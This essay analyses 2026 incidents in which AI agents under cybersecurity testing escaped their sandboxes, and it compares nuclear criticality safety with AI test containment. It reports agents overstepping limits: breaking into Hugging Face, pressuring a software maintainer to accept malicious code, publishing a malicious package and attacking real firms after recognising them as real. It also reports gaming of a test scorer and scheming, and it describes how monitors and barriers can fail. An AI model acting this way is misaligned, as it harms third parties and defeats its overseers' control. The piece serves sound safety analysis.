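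The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents were more likely to join in if they could spend longer on reasoning, and that it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get. A test for the most advanced models needs tasks that no earlier model has solved in order to measure progress. But an unsolved task may be broken rather than hard, and the agents rarely gave up on either kind.

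OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI brought in to study the models' behaviour, found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks properly, but their messages showed that they expected the scorer to reject such answers. In its August account, OpenAI largely agrees and adds that its own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag. The break-in therefore gained the agents nothing. OpenAI was also left with scores that poorly measured the skill under test, though the break-in itself was strong evidence of hacking ability.

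### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

In late May, before the evaluations that led to the break-in, an internal team noticed that an agent in training was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. OpenAI had not allowed either. The company now says it should have responded faster to some of these early signs.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and discovered the agents' unauthorised messages, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

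Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service that many tests shared. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and started a rebuilt version. They resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

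The repair was partial because it dealt with the flaws the agents had used but not with their habit of looking for flaws. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the messages between agents or understand their significance, although the company's responders had found those messages eight days before the outage response began. OpenAI therefore had the information it needed to question the restart, but the people making the decision did not.

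The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

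Staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of source code. Agents running on Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents gained full control of a group of research computers at OpenAI, though the company says the incident did not affect customer data.

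The agents also used passwords and keys already exposed on the internet to enter accounts at four more services run by other companies. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, wrote that the models had compromised four services. OpenAI gave a narrower description, saying that they entered one account at each service, two of them only to read, and that it had seen no sign of wider damage.

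### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main technical change is to stop relying on any one barrier. High-risk tests must now run inside separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider computing cluster. OpenAI says it built the controls so that a single compromised task or service cannot open a path to the internet or other internal networks. It is also developing tools that use its models to look for weaknesses in this isolation.

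The company's new monitoring requirement covers the kind of test that went wrong, and for models as capable as GPT-6 Astra it covers all tool use, not only training and evaluation. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue. The new 30-minute rule makes pausing the default, so had it been in place, it should have led them to stop the run if the alert counted as severe.

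However, such models can do a lot in thirty minutes. OpenAI's timeline shows that on 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's production credentials about half an hour after the first successful attack on the company began. The rule can therefore prevent a similar attack only if the monitors notice the preparations. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and tools to let staff halt every test of a given kind at once.

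Authority was another weakness, and OpenAI is writing a protocol that will specify which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. It has started to train models to report a broken task or stop safely, which addresses a cause that isolation cannot remove.

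While its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the new safeguards. The company described the cost and delay as significant and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 unauthorised messages, and found that 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini points out that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

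That week includes the attack but not most of the human decisions. The late-May observation, the advice of 27 June and the response to the outage all came before it, and OpenAI discovered the attack after it. The outside groups could therefore explain why the agents behaved as they did, but not why the company had let the tests continue. Forlini also criticises OpenAI for not publishing the prompt it had given the agents. The company did not respond to her questions about it.

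OpenAI says it commissioned the two groups to assess the models' behaviour. It hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its technical findings, and is reviewing its own decisions under the oversight of a board committee. METR thanked OpenAI for conversations with staff and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent. The access was generous within the chosen week. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result of the review of its own decisions, so that was the part of the investigation that most needed outsiders.

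### Tests with an open connection

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had switched off the developers' filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

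Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two, both in a single run. That implies that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so that rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way in other tests.

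In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving the system three days after the activity began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

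Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

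In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application belonging to one company. It stopped after concluding that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic is hopeful that newer models behave better, but rightly adds that three incidents under different conditions cannot establish this.

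At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular told Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), that it was still investigating and appreciated Anthropic's transparency. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first review had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it while assembling transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had offered the full set. The late discovery is a good argument for giving outside reviewers more than one week of records.

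Sibenco writes in an article on the incidents that Meta and OpenAI also each had an incident in Irregular's environment. If so, tests for three developers went wrong at the same contractor. An outside evaluator brings independent judgement, but a weakness at that one company can affect tests of several developers' models.

The table compares the incidents at the three organisations that have published their own accounts.

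| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Isolation failed | Granted on purpose | Left open by mistake |
| Dates | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | 25–28 July | January, and from April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | AISI's security team | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Most serious result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Failed attempt to plant malicious code | Unauthorised access to several organisations' systems |

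Better isolation would have helped in all of these cases, but for different reasons. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, and Anthropic needed to check that its barrier was in place. AISI had a sound barrier around its own systems, which the agents did not try to break, but it had no barrier between the agents and the public.

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, because a false statement in the prompt can explain why a model attacked a real system by mistake, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising the mistake.

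### Rules for test environments

The most detailed new rules come from Anthropic. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. It says that it follows the same list itself:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
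- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond what the prompt allows.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions of the environment. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a statement that there is no connection becomes false, and a model may take it as evidence that everything it can reach is part of the exercise.

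For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which gives staff time to investigate while the activity continues. Automatic blocking will sometimes end a legitimate test, but having to repeat a test does far less harm than a break-in.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations too. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its work. Later that month, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hoped to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

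The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers tests in which a model has tools, credentials or network access, or in which evaluators have reduced its safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. Rehearsal would have helped at OpenAI, where staff needed more than a week to find every version of the research model in use.

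The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI found that better instructions can make break-ins a hundred times rarer, but even then, if 700 agents would otherwise join an attack, about seven still would, and one may be enough to cause serious harm.

In early August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More such testing will give the government better information about the models, but it also creates more chances for a test to go wrong. The internal standards that companies have promised under the White House accord may reduce that risk.

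There is still disagreement over how far these rules should restrict internet access. Security experts told Alspach that the most capable models may need test environments with no outside connection. Anthropic would allow exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. A complete ban would make some tests less realistic, but the exception depends on monitoring that the developers introduced only after the summer's incidents. Until evaluators have shown that the monitoring works against models trying to get out, the experts' stricter approach is safer for tests without the usual safeguards.

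## Which nuclear practices could carry over to AI evaluation

People who write about AI safety often look to the nuclear industry, but mostly to its reactors, weapons and treaties. Nobody seems to have published work that applies criticality safety to the testing of AI models, but many of its practices have counterparts in AI testing. The counterparts are fairly close for barriers, alarms and accident reports, but much weaker for safety margins, because AI developers have nothing like k to measure them in.

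### What AI researchers have taken from the nuclear industry

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between states, or international bodies. Newer works cover domestic safety regulation and draw on nuclear power stations and their regulators for ideas about risk thresholds, audits, liability and incident reports. The review does not discuss any work on criticality safety.

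Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can still supply useful concepts and show which approaches failed. That is a fair defence of studying the history, but it is less help to anyone who has to isolate a model, because a borrowed safeguard works only if the conditions it depends on are also present.

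In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend defence in depth for AI safeguards, meaning several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one. They take from nuclear power the principles that layers should be independent, differ in design and include backups. But they conclude that nuclear practice is "not a good model to copy directly". Reactors come in a few well-studied designs, their accidents follow a limited number of paths, and operators can make them safe by shutting them down. AI systems vary more, and engineers find it harder to estimate how often a software safeguard will fail. Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as a model because its defenders also face changing systems and determined opponents.

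The point about shutdown applies to reactors more than to fuel plants. The Tokaimura plant had no switch to stop the reaction, which continued for about twenty hours. An evaluator can usually end a test more easily, as long as the model has not left anything running elsewhere.

Another borrowed practice is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that industries such as energy and petrochemicals adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies assess the whole risk. The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The process analysis in ANS-8.1 places the burden of proof the same way, but it has a definite goal,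 which is to show that the process stays subcritical. An AI developer must first define "safe enough". In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year.

Nobody knows how to measure such a small probability for an AI model, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their example would be adequate. They report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this and critics fear false assurance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) share this fear in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, pointing out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies and that they are less useful when risks are numerous or hard to model.

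In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of both estimating the risks and deciding which are acceptable, and of loosening terms such as "safety case" in the process.

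The criticism mainly concerns military AI, but it also applies to the capability thresholds that companies write for themselves. The contrast with nuclear safety is less clear-cut than it is made to seem, since specialists from the plants help write the ANS-8 standards. However, a nuclear regulator then has to approve the margin, and AI has no equivalent regulator.

### Chicago Pile-1

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, draw a different lesson from the first nuclear reactor. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Enrico Fermi's team stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a university stadium. On 2 December 1942, Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this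 time the radiation would climb without levelling off. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down. He had raised k to only 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks could not have prevented it without that understanding. They think AI developers are very far from understanding their models that well. The comparison with AI is sound, but the story is weaker evidence against procedures. Daghlian and Slotin also understood the physics, and each died because his hand slipped. Fermi knew where to stop because he understood the physics, but he also approached the threshold step by step, and the account mentions emergency cadmium that someone could have dumped into the pile.

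Even good theory can leave something out. *If Anyone Builds It* also recounts that the Castle Bravo bomb test had three times the expected yield because the bomb's designers thought one of its two kinds of lithium was inert.

### A multiplication factor for AI research

The nearest thing to criticality in the AI literature concerns development rather than testing. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number that resembles k for the process in which AI helps to build better AI:

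R = χ × a / σ

Here, a measures how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

The model shares several features with chain reactions. More staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that R is above 1. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of a development cycle, which is the time an improvement takes to come back in a new AI model, acts somewhat like the delay in delayed neutrons. However fast the research, an extra gain can multiply by at most R per cycle.

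Laboratories can also affect one another, like vessels of fissile material that stand too close together. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements, together they have an R of 1.1, although neither would exceed 1 alone.

Nobody has measured R, and Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations. Knowing R would also be of limited use to an evaluator, because a model can break out of a sandbox whether or not AI research is self-reinforcing.

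### Barriers and built-in safety

The double contingency principle is fairly similar to rules that developers introduced in summer 2026. OpenAI now puts independent network controls around the sandbox and around the wider computing cluster. Anthropic recommends a second sandbox when evaluators let a model look for ways out of the first.

Under the standards committee's reading of the double contingency principle, two network controls against the same escape guard against only one change. A model's attempt to escape would be a second change, but the principle requires each change to be unlikely. Evaluators cannot yet assume that escape attempts are rare, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack in July. OpenAI is trying to train models to report a broken task or stop safely, which may eventually make escape attempts unlikely enough to count as the second change.

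It is also unclear how independent the barriers are. Ee and colleagues describe how, in 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and the fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single switch prevented a detonation. In an AI test, several barriers could fail together because of a shared password, a misconfigured network or the model itself. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), a forum post, argues that no AI company has a method for deciding when a model under test may help build the systems that test it. If a model has written part of its own sandbox, a second sandbox with code by the same model adds less protection than it seems to.

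Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long assessed critical systems, worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly. Anthropic's incidents fit this concern, because an analysis of the model alone would not have covered the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor.

The preference for equipment over rules also has a counterpart in AI. Ziosi and colleagues apply the order of preference that safety engineers use: inherently safe design, then protective devices, then instructions. For AI models, they put changes to the training data first, because a model that never learned something dangerous doesn't need safeguards against using it. Some evidence suggests this can work for complex scientific knowledge. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable, since users can often restore it with new prompts or a little more training.

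Filtering may make a released model safer, but it does not help with a capability test, because an evaluator cannot measure how well a model can hack after removing that skill. The built-in protection has to be in the test environment, such as a sandbox with no physical connection to the internet. A prompt that forbids the model from going online is closer to an administrative control.

Some researchers would change the model's character instead. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) notes that engineers used added safety devices to contain the inherent weaknesses of early reactors, until Chernobyl showed that the devices could fail. It proposes that AI should learn values in the same training that gives it its abilities. Current methods fall short of that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model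 secretly works against its developers' wishes, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a large improvement, but 1 percent of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages at OpenAI would still be twelve agents, whereas the protection from a five-inch column applies to every batch.

### Margins and distance

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists safety buffers among the tools that AI could take from other industries. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows what such a buffer might look like. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and tools, and for further training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model has used up these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case. The buffer covers changes after the test, much as a batch limit allows for a second batch.

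Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. One partial substitute is to react to precursor capabilities, the weaker abilities that a model would show before it became dangerous. This gives the developer some room for error. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, praises Anthropic for its emphasis on these capabilities.

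Evaluators can set a cautious threshold, but they can't say how much margin it leaves unless they know how far their tests underestimate a model's ability. Nuclear engineers can check a computer code against assemblies with a known k. To check their tests the same way, evaluators would need models whose true ability they already knew.

The closest counterpart to distance is isolation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes two forms, sandboxing and air-gapping, which cuts a system's external connections. Both Anthropic's rules and the Australian guidance move in this direction. Unlike a quarter of a mile of ground, however, isolation can fail because of a software flaw. A single open connection can also remove most of its protection, while the protection from distance declines gradually as people come closer.

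Isolation can also distort the measurement. Moving the operators away from an assembly at Los Alamos did not change its k, but cutting off a model's internet access may change what it can do. AISI had allowed internet access for that reason.

Better protection may lead people to take more risks. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to use less mature systems sooner. ANS-8.10 explicitly makes a similar trade. It allows a higher chance of an accident behind shielding, which it can do because engineers can calculate the dose outside the shielding.

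### Alarms and the authority to stop

An alarm could do more in an AI test than in a fuel plant. A criticality alarm sounds after the first burst has delivered its dose, so it can protect people only from what follows. An AI agent, however, may spend hours or days preparing an attack. OpenAI estimated, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning, which suggests that an alarm can come before the harm.

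That time is useful only if somebody understands the alarm and acts on it. OpenAI now makes pausing the default after a severe alert, and Anthropic's filter ends the task without waiting for a person. These rules are at least as strict as the advice to leave a building when the alarm sounds. AI evaluation still lacks a common standard for alarms, as ANS-8.3 is for criticality alarms, and evidence that the monitors work when a model tries to avoid them.

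Rules for restarting a test matter as much as rules for stopping it. The reviewers of the Wood River Junction accident wanted a plan before anyone touched the system again. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its cybersecurity tests in July before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The protocol it is writing will name who may approve a restart, which would address the problem if that person also gets all the evidence.

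Japan's government could revoke JCO's licence, but no outsider has comparable authority in AI. Auditors under the White House accord will work under voluntary commitments. Under a heading about "gating critical experiments", *Taking control* (2023) argues that governments should forbid AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer can first show that it is safe. It cites a nuclear rule that a reactor may raise the cancer risk of people nearby by no more than 0.1 percent.

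The proposal concedes that AI experts do not know how to show safety in this way. Applied strictly, it would therefore work as a ban, even on some of the experiments that might supply the evidence. The nuclear standards avoid this problem by exempting critical experiments from the general rule and covering them in a separate standard. Dangerous AI tests have no separate standard yet, although the lists of practices from Anthropic and the Australian government could be a start.

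### Accident reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described their incidents within weeks or months, while accidents at early Soviet nuclear plants stayed out of the international record for decades. *AI Accidents*, an earlier report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had called on companies to share information about accidents and near misses.

*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, holds AI companies to the standard of American aviation, whose accident reports contain nearly 200 pages of data and analysis. METR and Redwood Research came closer to that standard with their 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack, but aviation investigators would also have examined the company's decisions.

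Nobody appears to have compiled a single technical history of accidents in AI tests, as Stratton began to do for criticality accidents in 1967. Such a history needs agreement on what to count. Hatz reports Ortega's proposal that developers decide in advance which events they will report. That would help with cases like Anthropic's, which the company found only when it went back through its records.

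### A quantity that nobody can calculate

All of the practices above depend on knowing roughly where the danger begins. Nuclear engineers can calculate k and check the result in an experiment. AI developers have test scores, which share no common unit, and a ten-point difference can mean a great deal in one test and almost nothing in another. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts the physics behind nuclear weapons with AI research that often advances by "throwing stuff at the wall and seeing what sticks".

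Criticality safety, like AI evaluation, began without the numbers it needed, because the American wartime plants came before the critical experiments. But the engineers already knew which quantity to measure and what would change it, while AI researchers are still looking for an equivalent.

Another reply is that plants seldom control k directly. Operators follow limits on mass or width, which they can check without doing any physics. The closest thing in AI is a limit on the computing power used in training. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) note that regulators like this measure because they can apply it before training starts, and that the EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But Toh and Jain add that the link between computing power and ability weakens as methods improve.

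A mass limit has a similar weakness, since it holds only for the shape and surroundings the engineer assumed. Those assumptions can stay true for decades, whereas the computing power an AI system needs can fall quickly. Ee and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years, a fixed limit on computing power would allow a system that would once have needed nearly 16 times as much. Other kinds of AI may improve at a different pace, but any such limit would need frequent revision.

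Toh and Jain also want a fixed ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build a system. Their diagram of the ceiling has scales that show only an order from less to more, and its curves are labelled as illustrative. The aim is sensible, but an evaluator could not yet tell whether a model was above or below the ceiling.

### A hazard that looks for gaps

Unlike uranium, an AI model can try to escape its containment. Ee and colleagues cite determined adversaries as a reason to learn from cybersecurity, and their argument has become stronger since 2023 because the model under test can now be one of those adversaries.

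An AI agent that tries to get past its safeguards undermines the arithmetic behind double contingency, which relies on two safeguards that fail at random seldom being out of action together. Once the agent has got past one safeguard, it starts to work on the other. The chance of an accident then depends on whether the agent can find a way through before somebody notices, and two weak barriers may delay it only briefly.

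Criticality safety has some experience with purposeful behaviour, because people also look for gaps in safeguards, as the workers at Tokaimura did. The NRC asks whether anyone would have a motive to get round a safeguard. An evaluator can ask the same about a model, and the answer should have been yes for a model given a task that nobody has ever solved.

Nuclear practice is a better guide to how many barriers an evaluator needs than to how strong each one must be, because the workers at Tokaimura were few, wanted to save effort, and had no interest in defeating the safeguards for its own sake. They also moved much more slowly than AI agents can. JCO's staff took years to drift from the approved procedure to the fatal one, while OpenAI's agents went from a repaired network to the internet in about a day.

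### Safeguards that fail together

Copies of one model share its faults. If an agent has learned to treat a false claim in its prompt as permission to attack, the thousand other copies in the same test have learned it too, and a monitor that runs on the same model may have as well. Using more copies to check one another may therefore add little safety.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the risk that methods meant to make AI models behave well will fail together. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that rises to one time in ten, and the other nine add no protection to the first.

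Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven general conditions under which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one are all cheap to use with current models, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to a model that learns good behaviour in training and then behaves differently elsewhere.

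The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies therefore have little incentive to build it, much as Soviet managers had little incentive to give up their wide vessels.

These results come from theoretical judgement rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They also left out monitoring and capability tests. The omission matters because a blocked network connection does not share the faults of the model behind it. Nuclear engineers would recognise the remedy of combining safeguards that work in different ways. Dung and Mai likewise suggest prioritising methods whose weaknesses differ from those of existing methods, even if the new ones are less reliable by themselves.

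### Tests that the model can recognise

A vessel of uranium solution has the same k whether or not anyone is measuring it. A model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by hiding an ability or being more careful than usual, either of which would make it look safer than it is.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in which a former ExxonMobil engineer compares AI with the oil industry, explains the danger of training models to pass deception tests by distinguishing evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre on a moving car is evident, while a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. Evaluators sometimes set up situations in which a model could gain from deceiving them. If developers then train the model to pass those tests, it may become honest, or it may become better at recognising the tests, which would turn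 an evident failure into a hidden one.

Fuel plants also had hidden failures, such as the level indicator in Siberia that could not detect organic liquid. But engineers who found such a fault could replace the instrument, and the fissile solution did not adapt to the new one.

Evaluators can look at evidence other than the score, such as transcripts, which exposed the cheating in OpenAI's biology test and helped METR and Redwood Research explain the July attack. Transcripts are useful in this way as long as the reasoning in them reflects what the model is doing. Developers who penalise suspicious reasoning in training risk losing that evidence too.

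In the 2026 incidents, some of Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake. They took real companies for part of an exercise, and may have done more harm than if they had known where they were. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model's uncertainty about its situation always makes a test more accurate or safer.

### Whether AI allows time to learn

The 22 process accidents killed nine people, but none had significant radiation consequences beyond the site. Engineers could therefore investigate each one, replace the vessels and rewrite the rules. Even so, 16 accidents happened before they became rare.

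There is a reasonable case that AI evaluators can also learn from small accidents. The known accidents in AI tests did limited damage and led to new barriers and monitors within weeks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. On this view, evaluators should expect some failures, keep them small and publish them, much as the people who wrote the nuclear standards did.

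Yudkowsky and Soares think the opportunity to learn from mistakes will run out. *Will there be warning shots?*, from their *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. Any warning would come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build a better defensive AI faster.

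MIRI's engineer compares the risk from AI with a limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Even the lower figure is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, as the engineer admits, because the survey asked for opinions about a whole field, while Compton had calculations about a single event. But if the experts are even remotely right, developers cannot plan to learn from the worst accident, because nobody would survive it.

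What evaluators learn from a leaking sandbox will also apply to the next model, but lessons about how models behave are less durable. Plutonium had the same properties in 1965 as in 1953, so what engineers learned from one accident helped them understand the next. A new AI model can differ from the last in exactly the way that made the last one safe, and Dung and Mai count a jump in ability among the most common ways safety methods fail. The July incidents are good evidence about models as capable as those OpenAI had that month, but by early August the company was testing a stronger one.
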